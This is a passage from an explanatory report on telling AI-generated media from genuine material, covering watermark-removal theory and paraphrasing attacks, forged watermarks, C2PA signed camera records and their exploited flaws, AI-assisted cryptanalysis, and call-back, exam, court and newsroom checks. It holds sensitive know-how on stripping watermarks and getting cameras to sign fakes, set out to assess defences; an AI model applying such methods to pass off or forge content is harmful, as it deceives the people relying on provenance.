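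The proof gives the attacker two "oracles", meaning sources of help that the attacker can consult repeatedly:

1. A quality oracle judges how well a text answers the original request.
2. A perturbation oracle makes a random change to the text. It may often make the text worse, but it must have some minimum chance of keeping the quality at least as high.
3. The attacker uses both to take a random walk through the possible answers, keeping changes that preserve quality and discarding the rest.
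4. The proof assumes that this walk mixes. It must be able to reach all the good answers, and after enough steps its position must hardly depend on where it started.
5. The final text then contains almost no information about the key. The detector flags it about as rarely as it flags text written without the watermark, so the attacker's chance of being caught is close to the false positive rate.

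A developer can't stop attackers from editing out a watermark by marking every good answer, because the detector would then flag good answers written by people. When a request has only one good answer, an attacker can't change it without spoiling it, but there is also no room to hide a watermark.

The theorem rules out what Zhang and colleagues call strong watermarks, which nobody can remove without noticeably lowering quality. It does not rule out weak ones, which survive copying and limited editing. Weak watermarks still identify chatbot answers that people paste unchanged, and they can help developers keep AI text out of their training data.

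Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack on text from Llama 2, a small open model. The average z-score for the green-list method fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and the watermarks from two other schemes also weakened. When the attacks succeeded, GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Do the theorem's assumptions hold?

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions on the green-list method and two newer schemes, SIR and Adaptive. The researchers changed texts in seven ways, from replacing single words to paraphrasing whole documents.

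The walks didn't mix. Language models compared each text, after up to 1,000 changes, with two possible starting texts to identify which one it came from. If the walks had mixed, the models could only have guessed, but they eventually got all 4,555 cases right.

The quality judgments were also unreliable. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared automated judgments of 795 altered texts with people's, and the best automated judge had an F1 score of only 77%. These errors add up over a long attack, because the attacker keeps some changes that damage the text and rejects some good ones.

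On average, the attacks removed the watermark in 26% of attempts. Human reviewers compared a sample of the successful results with the originals and found that quality had dropped in about 60% of the sample. About 10% of attempts both removed the watermark and preserved quality.

These results show that the theorem's conditions were far from met in 2025, but watermarks could still be removed. Mixing guarantees removal but isn't necessary for it, since a quarter of the altered texts lost the mark even though all of them still resembled their sources. An attacker would also choose the best method rather than an average one. After human review, the best method succeeded in about 49% of attempts against SIR, 23% against the green-list method and 18% against Adaptive, though reviewers saw at most 20 texts for each combination.

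Access to the detector would help attackers further. If they could have stopped when the detection score was lowest, the average success rate before human review would have been 36% instead of 26%. This is a reason to restrict access to detectors, but restrictions would also exclude many people with an honest need to check a text.

### What better models change

Several of the obstacles that Harel-Canada and colleagues found come from the limits of the models they used. The best judge of quality was a version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and they expect reasoning models to judge better. One document-level attack was also slow, taking 213 seconds per step, so a walk of 100 steps would take about six hours. Faster models would shorten that.

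Better models can also make larger changes without spoiling the text. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that nobody could turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time while keeping every version a good story. An attacker who makes only small edits may therefore be stuck near the original. A model that can rewrite whole scenes coherently doesn't have to go through the bad versions in between.

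*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) found in preliminary tests that paraphrasing watermarked translations often lowered their quality. The study attributes this to paraphrasing models that weren't yet strong enough, so this limit on paraphrasing attacks may not last.

Ordinary paraphrasing already seems to work well against watermarks in other text. *VOW* (2026) tested several watermarking schemes against synonym replacement and against paraphrasing by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Paraphrasing weakened the watermarks far more than synonym replacement did, and none of the schemes remained reliably detectable after it.

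*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of 59 texts in which a detector had found SynthID-Text. The detector's weakness limits what this result shows. It had found the mark in only 20% of the SynthID texts before paraphrasing, and had a false positive rate of 5.4%. A text that barely passes the threshold needs little change to fall below it. The test used an open-source version of the method, so Google's and Anthropic's own systems may do better. In another test the paper cites, the true positive rate for SynthID-Text was still 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation.

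A paraphrase by an ordinary chatbot may lose the watermark but keep the chatbot's style, so a verifier who checks for both will catch some texts that either check alone would miss.

### How much damage a mark can survive

Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't specify how much an attacker has to change. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, derived an exact limit for schemes that hide a mark in a string of symbols. If there are q possible symbols, no scheme can reliably survive random changes to more than this share of them:

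limit = 1 − 1/q

For bits, which have two possible values, the limit is half. For an alphabet of four symbols it is three quarters.

Suppose an attacker replaces every symbol with one chosen at random from the q possible symbols. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/q, so on average the attacker changes a share of 1 − 1/q. The new string is random and contains no trace of the original. A detector that withstands this much damage must classify the string as marked, but a detector with few false positives must classify a random string as unmarked, so no detector can have both properties.

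More computing power or a longer key wouldn't help, because the string no longer contains the information. Below the limit, a simple scheme works, at least in theory. The key serves as the marked string, and the detector accepts anything close enough to it.

In the green-list method for watermarking text, each word is effectively one bit, green or red. A replacement word still has a 50% chance of being green, so even replacing every word in an all-green text changes only about half of the bits. Someone would therefore have to rewrite nearly all of the text to reach the limit.

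### Why images can lose a mark more easily

An image can hold a much larger watermark than a short text can. Francati and colleagues examined a watermark for the image generator Stable Diffusion that hides a code in the random noise the generator starts from. The code determines whether each of the noise's 16,384 numbers is positive or negative. To read the code, the detector works backward from the finished image to estimate the noise.

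The code survived some kinds of heavy damage. JPEG compression strong enough to visibly degrade a picture changed 32% of the signs, and the decoder, the program that reconstructs the code, could still correct most of the errors. But trimming a thin border and resizing the picture to its original size changed nearly half of the signs, though the picture looked almost the same. In more than 1,000 test cases, the decoder never recovered the code.

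Compression changes the pixels but leaves everything in place. Resizing shifts the whole picture onto a new grid, so working backward from it gives very different noise.

The picture may still have contained evidence of the mark. In the one example that Francati and colleagues show in detail, 48% of the signs had changed, not 50%. With 16,384 signs, someone who had kept a copy of the original code would find about 316 more matches than expected by chance (z = 4.9). A detector might also recover the mark by trying to undo the resizing before looking for the code. The attack defeated this scheme's decoder, but other schemes may withstand it.

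Removing a watermark takes an attacker much more effort with text than with images. Text usually has to be rewritten extensively, which can introduce errors or change the meaning. An image can lose its mark through an ordinary edit that viewers don't notice, and people often crop and resize pictures without meaning to hide anything.

### Forged marks

An attacker may instead want to add a watermark to text that the model never wrote, for example to make an AI company seem responsible for a threat or to get an honest student accused of cheating. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues showed that attackers could learn enough about a green-list scheme from a model's output to write text that the scheme's detector flagged as watermarked.

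The usual guarantee against false positives assumes that the writer's words have no connection to the watermark's key. Someone who has studied watermarked text can violate that assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover this attack. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, argue that the guarantee is too narrow even for honest people, now that so many read and reuse text from watermarked models.

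One proposal is to judge watermarks against an ideal in which the company keeps a complete log of its model's answers. A text counts as the model's only if it matches something in the log under a stated rule. Such a log would be almost impossible to fool, but the company would have to store every conversation, which raises privacy problems. A good watermark would identify the same texts as the log without requiring anyone to keep one.

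Digital signatures could prevent forgery, but an ordinary signature becomes invalid if a single letter changes, and a useful watermark has to survive small edits. Earlier schemes that hid signatures in text were therefore hard to forge but easy to remove by editing the text.

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, found a way to combine the two properties:

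1. The model writes its answer in blocks of equal size.
2. A program computes a short summary of each block, designed so that a verifier can later tell whether another block is close to the original. The program signs the summary with the secret key.
3. The program hides the summary and signature in the word choices of the next block.
4. The verifier extracts them from each block and compares them with the block before.

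Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a text passes only if everything before its final block closely resembles something the model wrote. Neither seeing many marked texts nor having a better language model helps a forger. Such a mark would authenticate the text, whereas an ordinary watermark provides statistical evidence, which someone may have faked.

A forger could still make a small but important change, such as altering the dose in a marked medical answer, and the mark would survive because the scheme tolerates small edits. Lin and colleagues therefore also designed a version that lets a verifier recover most of the model's original wording and see what changed.

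The scheme is a mathematical construction that nobody has yet shown to work in a real chatbot. It tolerates replaced symbols but not inserted or deleted ones, which would shift the blocks out of line. It also needs text with enough free choices to hold a signature in every block. A thorough paraphrase destroys this mark too.

### Generators that add no mark

All these schemes work only if whoever runs the model adds the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that SynthID-Text can't identify text from companies that don't use it, and that enforcing watermarks on open models is difficult. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, controls the program that picks its words and can leave out the watermarking step. Even if developers watermarked every future model, people could keep using the unmarked ones they have already downloaded.

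Attackers don't have to remove a watermark if a model that doesn't watermark its output is good enough for the job. They can also have such a model rewrite the output of a better model that does. If they use an open base model, the text may lack both a watermark and the style that passive detectors recognize.

A missing watermark is weaker evidence of human writing when writers try to avoid watermarks. Suppose 500 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and 400 of those have a detectable mark. Of the 600 essays without one, 100 (17%) are AI-written, so a missing mark makes AI use considerably less likely. If students learn about the check and most of the cheaters switch to unmarked models, perhaps only 50 essays will have a mark. Of the remaining 950, 450 (47%) will be AI-written, barely below the 50% rate among all the essays.

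A missing watermark doesn't show whether AI wrote a text if the author had a reason to avoid one. It also can't clear an honest student whom a passive detector has wrongly flagged, because an essay generated by a model that doesn't watermark its output would have no watermark either.

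## What can a signed record prove about a photo, video or document?

A signed record can prove that a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed the signed parts since, but not that the scene in a photograph was real or that the statements in a document are true. Better image generators don't make signatures easier to forge, so attackers look for ways to make a genuine device sign a fake. A viewer can conclude very little from a missing record, because most genuine files probably don't have one either.

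### One photograph from camera to viewer

The main industry standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, according to C2PA (2025). Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that follows the standard. Under the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, this is roughly what happens:

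1. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.
2. It lists some facts about the file, such as the camera model and the hash.
3. It signs the list with a secret key and puts the list and signature in the image file. A certificate from an approved authority shows whose key it is.
4. An editor crops the picture in compatible software. The software adds a second record, which describes the crop, refers to the first record and contains a hash of the new version.
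5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and certificates, and displays the results.

The viewer can check the last hash against the cropped picture, but usually can't check the first hash because it belongs to the full picture, which the viewer doesn't have. The viewer therefore has to trust the editing software's statement that it only cropped the image. Apple (2026) criticizes C2PA for this reason. If an attacker compromises any program in the chain, the viewer can't tell.

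Suppose a forger generates a picture of a flood that never happened. To reuse the photographer's record, the forger would need a fake with the same hash, and finding one would take about 2^256 attempts for a 256-bit hash. To make a new record, the forger would need a trusted secret key. Computing a common type of secret key from its public counterpart takes about 2^128 steps with the best published methods. Neither number depends on how realistic the fake is.

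The same kind of certificate has protected PDF documents since 2000. For some documents, a signature also comes close to proving that the content is true. A university decides who has graduated, so its signature on a diploma is enough to show that the holder did. But a supplier's signature on an invoice shows that the supplier sent it, not that the goods arrived.

### Real photographs of fake scenes

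The easiest way to get a signature on a fake is to display an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. This takes no technical skill. The resulting record is accurate because the camera did capture that light.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses depth information to tell a three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. Apple's Reference Image, a signing mode that came with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, analyzes the raw sensor data for signs of fraud. But Gregory (2026) writes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether this analysis looks for photographed screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the issue of photographed screens when Apple published the design.

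Checking whether the camera photographed a screen is passive detection, so better displays could make it harder. The signature still helps because it forces the forger to capture the fake with a physical camera, which takes more work than uploading a file. That work would be a nuisance for a forger who needs 10,000 fake images, but someone who needs a single picture of a damaged car for an insurance claim could easily do it. Depth checks also can't detect a staged scene with real people and objects.

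### Cameras that sign the wrong thing

A thief who copied a camera's secret key could sign any file. In the best-documented failures, however, the attacker got the device to sign with its key without extracting it.

Nikon added C2PA records to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken. Heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes how the multiple-exposure function could combine a stored file from another camera with a plain black picture, after which the camera signed the result as its own. Horshack later got a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated image, so a check for photographed screens would have found nothing.

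Nikon suspended the service, but according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), this only stopped more users from installing certificates, and cameras that already had one could still sign photos. In a notice published by Nikon Rumors, Nikon then told users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Verifiers should stop trusting a key once its certificate is revoked, so honest photographers' records from those weeks lost their value along with the fakes.

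Phones have a similar weakness. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that someone who controls a phone's operating system can make the phone's security chip sign an AI-generated image, even if the camera app has C2PA's highest current security rating.

Apple's system addresses this problem by moving the signature closer to the lens:

1. The image sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's operating system receives them.
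2. The phone adds two signed times from Apple's servers, one from before the photograph and one from after it. The earlier one is typically about 15 minutes old or less.
3. If the photographer wants a viewable version, Apple's servers check the signatures, process the raw data with software that outside experts can inspect, and sign the result.

An attacker who takes over the phone's software still can't replace the pixels without invalidating the sensor's signature. If a sensor signs fakes, Apple can revoke single photographs or everything from that sensor, whereas Nikon had to revoke all its certificates. But the viewer has to trust Apple's hardware and servers, and the photographer has to own one of two phone models and turn the mode on beforehand.

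### Errors in the checking software

Revocation works only if the viewer's software checks for it. C2PA makes this check optional, partly because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is viewing. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that one of Adobe's checking tools still showed the signature on a fake from the Nikon camera as valid, months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Another approved tool reported the same signature as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

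A security analysis of the whole C2PA standard found weaknesses in how it protects times and locations. The researchers could replace the signed time on a picture without the checking tools noticing, because nothing in the signed data refers to that time, so an old photograph could appear recent. They also changed the location stored in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and the picture still passed verification. C2PA lets a device leave some data outside the signature so that people can delete their location later, but this also lets anyone insert a false one. Signing the location separately would let people delete it without letting anyone change it.

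Most of the misleading images that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from X were genuine pictures with false captions. A reliable record of when and where each picture was taken could expose many of those captions as false.

Records can also expire. C2PA acknowledges that a record without a trusted timestamp becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires, even though the specification describes a photograph's record as valid indefinitely. A picture from a pilot program run by Arizona's secretary of state passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

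Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They found problems in how the standard and its products use cryptography, but none in the cryptography itself. Most of these problems look fixable, and Google and C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. But version 2.4 of the standard, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining problems.

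### Lost records and inattentive viewers

Anyone can delete a record. C2PA states that its standard offers no protection against complete removal, and social media platforms often remove records without meaning to deceive anyone. A platform that shrinks a picture to save bandwidth changes the file, so the old hash no longer matches even if the picture looks the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots and most ways of uploading a file strip the record.

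A verifier can sometimes recover a missing record. The photographer's software stores a copy of the record online and either hides a watermark in the picture or computes a fingerprint, a code that stays similar after small changes. The verifier can then use the watermark or fingerprint to look up the record. But a match that tolerates small changes is less secure than an exact hash, since an attacker may be able to design a different picture that also matches. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites research on such attacks. C2PA recommends that a person review any record found through a fingerprint.

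Even an intact record doesn't help viewers who don't look at it. Someone scrolling through hundreds of posts has little reason to open the details of each picture, while a photo editor can routinely check them before publishing. Records are therefore likely to help newsrooms, insurers and courts before they help the general public. Viewers can also easily take a label such as "Captured with a camera" to mean "this happened", and Golaszewski and colleagues found that some of the standard's promoters had encouraged such misunderstandings.

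### What a missing record means

Camera and software makers have gradually adopted signed records. Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA records in October 2023. Google's Pixel phones can create them, Adobe's editing programs can preserve them, and some image generators attach them to their output. Sony opened its paid verification service to individual photographers in December 2026, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, but the service covers only still images.

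Viewers will find a record less often than membership and product launches suggest. The camera has to support signing, the photographer often has to turn it on, every program along the way has to preserve the record, and the platform has to display it. If each step independently had a 50% chance of success, about 6% of photographs would reach the viewer with a visible record.

Low adoption affects valid and missing records differently. Let *r* be the share of genuine pictures that reach the viewer with a valid record, and *s* the share of fakes that do. A valid record multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by *r*/*s*. A missing record multiplies the odds that it is fake by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *r*). Suppose 1 in 1,000 fakes has a valid record.

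| Genuine pictures with a record | A valid record multiplies the odds of "genuine" by | A missing record multiplies the odds of "fake" by |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 500 | 2 |
| 90% | 900 | 10 |
| 99% | 990 | 100 |

If a picture is equally likely to be genuine or fake before the check, a valid record makes it 95% likely to be genuine, even if only 2% of genuine pictures have a record. When so few have one, a missing record barely changes the probability that a picture is genuine. A missing record is strong evidence of a fake only when nearly all genuine pictures have one.

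The first photographers to adopt signed records benefit even if nobody else uses the system, because a valid record gives them an answer when people call their real footage fake. WITNESS, the human rights organization where Gregory works, began building trustworthy camera tools about 15 years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria in this way.

But this benefit is easily lost while adoption is low. If forgers got valid records onto 2% of fakes, records would be as common among fakes as among genuine pictures, so having one would not be evidence that a picture is genuine. Failures like Nikon's therefore matter even if few people exploit them.

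Signing can also become common within a small group long before it does among the public. If a news agency required signed originals from all its photographers, its editors would have good reason to question an unsigned picture from one of them. But they shouldn't expect a signed record from a witness who filmed a flood on an old phone.

### Risks to photographers

Treating unsigned pictures as suspicious would hurt people who can't afford a new camera and people who are afraid to sign. A record that includes the photographer's name or links several pictures to one device could help a government find whoever photographed a massacre. Even if the record contains no name, knowing who took one picture could reveal who took the others from the same camera.

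C2PA lets people remove some sensitive details and recommends that participation be optional for creators, but an employer or platform could still make records compulsory. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, the coalition's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

Apple's system uses one company signature for all finished pictures, so outsiders can't tell whether two came from the same phone. A signature can therefore prove that a picture came from a real camera without identifying the photographer. But the system depends on Apple's servers working as promised, and a photographer who distrusts Apple can't choose another company to provide the same service.

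### AI attacks on the mathematics

So far, attackers have mainly bypassed the cryptography, but they could also try to break it. AI models have become good at finding weaknesses in cryptographic schemes.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work needed to forge a signature from about 2^128 steps to 2^64. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK wasn't yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

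In November, Anthropic published results on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, including NIST's ML-DSA signature standard, depend on lattice problems being hard. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. As the size *n* of each structured part grows, the algorithm's running time grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*), far more slowly than researchers had expected.

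A group of outside cryptographers explains in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) why this doesn't break ML-DSA. The standard keeps *n* fixed at 256 and gains security by using more parts, so the slower growth doesn't directly help an attacker. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-DSA's smallest version this way. Older attacks would take less computation but are also far from feasible. The group expects the algorithm to improve soon. Other results in the same collection strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

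NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. That assurance doesn't cover the older schemes that most systems still use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and didn't name the schemes.

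The signature algorithms used in camera records could need replacing, though nobody has announced a break in them. The seven algorithms listed in docs.rs' *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, which follows the first version of the C2PA standard, all use RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break.

For now, flaws in devices are probably the greater danger. Buchanan argues that, partly because of language models, people are finding ways to take over phones faster than Google can fix the flaws. AI can therefore help attackers against signed records by finding mistakes in software and mathematics, rather than by making better pictures.

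### Replacing a broken scheme

When someone breaks a signature scheme, its users can switch to another, but switching can be slow and expensive. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US government has set a 2031 deadline for moving its most important systems to post-quantum signatures, and that the National Security Agency warns that organizations that buy the wrong equipment now may face costly replacements. A camera whose chip can produce only older signatures might never be able to switch.

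Old photographs need protection before the scheme used to sign their records is broken. Afterward, a forger could create a record that appears to come from a camera in 2025, and a verifier couldn't distinguish it from a real one. An archive can prevent this by having a trusted service sign the old records and the current date with a stronger scheme while the old one is still secure. Later verifiers would then know that the records existed before anyone could forge them.

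A verifier who can no longer detect fakes has no such replacement, because no detector can separate fakes from genuine items once their distributions are identical. With signatures, defenders create the difference between genuine and fake items, and they can make it larger. Each additional bit of security doubles the work of forging a signature but adds little to the work of signing.

Defenders can also sign each file with two schemes that depend on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. CIRG recommends such combinations, along with systems that let users replace a scheme quickly. These precautions assume that at least one practical scheme will remain secure, which cryptographers have good reasons to believe but haven't proved.

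## Which institutional and contextual checks work even against perfect fakes?

A check works against a perfect fake if the attacker also has to control something independent of the content, such as a secret signing key, a phone number already on file, a seat in an exam hall, a witness who was present, or a satellite image taken the next day. None of these requires the verifier to judge how real something looks or sounds, and people relied on most of them long before generative AI.

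### What a second channel adds

Suppose a fake call from a chief executive convinces an employee 80% of the time. The company then requires the employee to hang up and call the executive on the number in its own directory before paying. Fraudsters get past this call-back 2% of the time, perhaps because the employee skips it. If the two checks fail independently, the share of attempts that succeed is

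0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016, or 1.6%

A flawless fake voice would pass as real 100% of the time instead of 80%, but only 2% of attempts would succeed. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) recommends confirming requests on a number registered in advance, because an attacker would have to compromise two channels at once.

A stolen phone account weakens this protection. Suppose the company measured the 2% in tests where nobody had tampered with the executive's phone. In 5% of real attempts, however, the fraudster has persuaded the phone company to move the executive's number to another SIM card. The fraudster then answers the call-back in the same cloned voice, so the call-back adds nothing:

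0.95 × 1.6% + 0.05 × 80% = 5.5%

That is more than three times the original figure, and stolen numbers account for almost three quarters of the successful frauds. Confirming the request in person would help, but a code sent by text message wouldn't, because it would go to the same stolen number. The directory also needs protection, since a fraudster who gets the help desk to change the executive's listed number doesn't have to steal the real one.

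### Payments

A Hong Kong employee of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, paid out about HK$200 million after a fake video meeting. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, shows that the fake was far from perfect. Police believe the fraudsters made the video in advance from public footage, so the people on screen couldn't respond to the employee. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

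The employee had been suspicious at first but set the doubts aside, according to Fortune (2024). Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts as instructed, the South China Morning Post reports. The fraud came to light when the employee contacted headquarters, according to Business Insider. Contacting headquarters on the first day would probably have exposed the fraud before any money left, even if the imitation had been live and flawless.

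Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, to test the caller with questions, and to confirm requests for money by phone. A head turn would have exposed the Arup video but probably wouldn't expose a live face swap, whereas a call to a known number works against both.

For large payments, call-backs cost little compared with the losses they prevent. A company that makes 2,000 of them a year, each taking ten minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, would spend $20,000 a year. If a successful fraud cost $2.7 million, as at the Rhode Island bank, cutting the success rate from 80% to 1.6% would save an average of about $2.1 million per attempt, enough to pay for about a century of call-backs.

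A second approver helps only if they check something the first employee didn't. If they only ask that employee whether the payment is real, they are relying on someone the fraudster has already convinced.

Delaying a payment gives people time to notice a fraud. If the Arup transfers were equal and evenly spread over seven days, and the employee contacted headquarters at the end of that period, a three-day hold on payments to new accounts would have saved about HK$86 million. A hold only helps if someone uses the time to check, and it also delays payments to honest suppliers.

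Fraudsters also need a bank account to receive the money, and a better fake doesn't provide one. In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most individuals and very small businesses tricked into sending domestic payments, normally up to £85,000. A company of Arup's size wouldn't qualify. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to check new customers more carefully. The rule may also make some customers less careful and lead banks to delay more genuine payments.

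Individuals can use call-backs too. In *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, Huffman (2026) advises people to place the call themselves. Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025, according to FBI figures reported in *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026).

### Exams and coursework

A university that supervises an exam controls what students can use while they write, so it doesn't need to know whether an essay reads like a chatbot's. Students can still cheat with a hidden device or send someone else in their place, but a model that writes more like a human doesn't make either easier.

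*Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) collects other methods from teachers, including weekly milestones for long assignments, short in-class writing, and very specific instructions. The suggestions come from classroom practice, not experiments, and some depend on the limits of older models. For example, one suggestion is to ask about news from after a model's training, but this does little to stop a chatbot that can search the web.

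Drafts and version histories show how an argument developed, which is useful when students are honest. But a student can copy out a chatbot's essay by hand, and an AI agent can write a rough draft and revise it over several days. Comparing coursework with a sample written in class is passive detection, and a student could give the model that sample to imitate. These records are much stronger evidence when a teacher also questions the student about them in person.

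The staff time for a course of 300 students might look like this, leaving out grading:

| Check | What could defeat it | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Three-hour written exam with six supervisors | A hidden device or a stand-in | 18 hours |
| Twenty-minute oral exam for everyone, with one examiner | A hidden earpiece or a stand-in | 100 hours |
| Twenty-minute oral exam for a random 10% | The same, or not being selected | 10 hours |
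| Version history alone | Copying, or an agent that drafts and revises | Very little |

Questioning a random sample of students about their work is a reasonable compromise. If 10% of students are selected for each assignment, and the examiner catches 90% of the selected students who can't explain their own work, a cheater has a 9% chance of being caught on each assignment and a 61% chance over ten. A student who has studied a chatbot's essay carefully might still pass, but that student has at least learned the material.

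Exams in a hall can't measure some things that coursework can, such as whether a student can research a question for a month and revise the answer. They are also harder for distance learners and some disabled students, and oral exams can penalize students who are anxious or working in a second language. Supervising students by webcam avoids the travel, but it brings back the problems of live video and requires the university to watch students in their homes.

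### Courts

US federal law already gives weight to calls made to a known number. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. For a phone conversation, the party can do this by showing that someone called the number assigned to a particular person and that the circumstances show this person answered. But the rule also allows a witness who knows a voice to identify it on a recording, which is much weaker evidence now that most listeners mistake a clone for the speaker.

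*Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents a forthcoming article by three Florida State University researchers. They argue that authentication rules assume judges and juries can distinguish genuine from synthetic media, or can at least tell when they can't.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) describes a draft Rule 901(c) for court evidence challenged as a deepfake, which the committee had prepared but not approved by May. The party challenging an item would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding that it is a deepfake. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

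The other proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed. It would apply reliability standards like those for expert witnesses. Critics called the draft overbroad and premature, according to Lexvisio (2026), and the committee paused it and scheduled a conference with experts for October 15. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving the whole project, partly because of the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI.

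Courts have also seen few disputed deepfakes. Testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026) cites a November 2025 finding that no reported case had discussed a deepfake offered as evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI and Meta warned that such fakes could challenge the courts, but there were still few reported cases, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

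Counts of reported cases are unreliable because a successful fake leaves no ruling about authenticity. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. The government later dropped the charges without explanation, and the fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The committee learned of the case from a judge's survey response.

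A chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence and when, wouldn't necessarily have helped. Dashti (2026) explains in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* that a chain of custody and a hash can show that nobody changed a file after investigators acquired it, but not that the file was genuine when someone first created or uploaded it. For that, a court needs evidence about the event itself, such as testimony from people who were there. Witnesses can lie or misremember, but lawyers can question them under oath, and a better video generator doesn't make a false witness's account more consistent with phone records or other witnesses' accounts.

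### Newsrooms

Journalists and human rights investigators compare footage with other evidence about the same place and time. Dashti lists location and time analysis, weather data, satellite images, witnesses and the file's history on social platforms. These checks expose many crude fakes and false captions, but not all of them work against a perfect fake.

The best checks use facts that a forger can't control, or that nobody knew when the video first appeared. Suppose a video appears to show a missile hitting an apartment block at four in the afternoon. An editor can check the street against a map, the shadows against the sun's position and the weather against that day's report. A careful forger can look up the same information and make the video match it. But a satellite image taken the next morning would show the building intact unless the forger altered the satellite company's archive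 or destroyed the building.

Having several sources helps only if they are independent. If each of three witnesses has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If all three are describing the same clip they saw online, the chance is still 10%. One person with a good generator could make videos of an event from five angles, so they don't count as five independent sources. A reporter learns much more by finding the people behind the accounts and speaking to them separately.

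X generally displays a Community Note, a reader's correction to a post, only if users who usually disagree rate it helpful, which makes it harder for one political side to control which notes appear. A note would work even against a perfect fake if it linked to the original photograph or an official record rather than relying on visual flaws such as odd-looking hands. Raters who agree haven't confirmed the note independently if they all looked at the same picture, and a note may appear only after most viewers have seen the post.

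### When people dismiss genuine evidence

As fakes improve, someone caught in a genuine recording can more easily claim that it is fake. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend".

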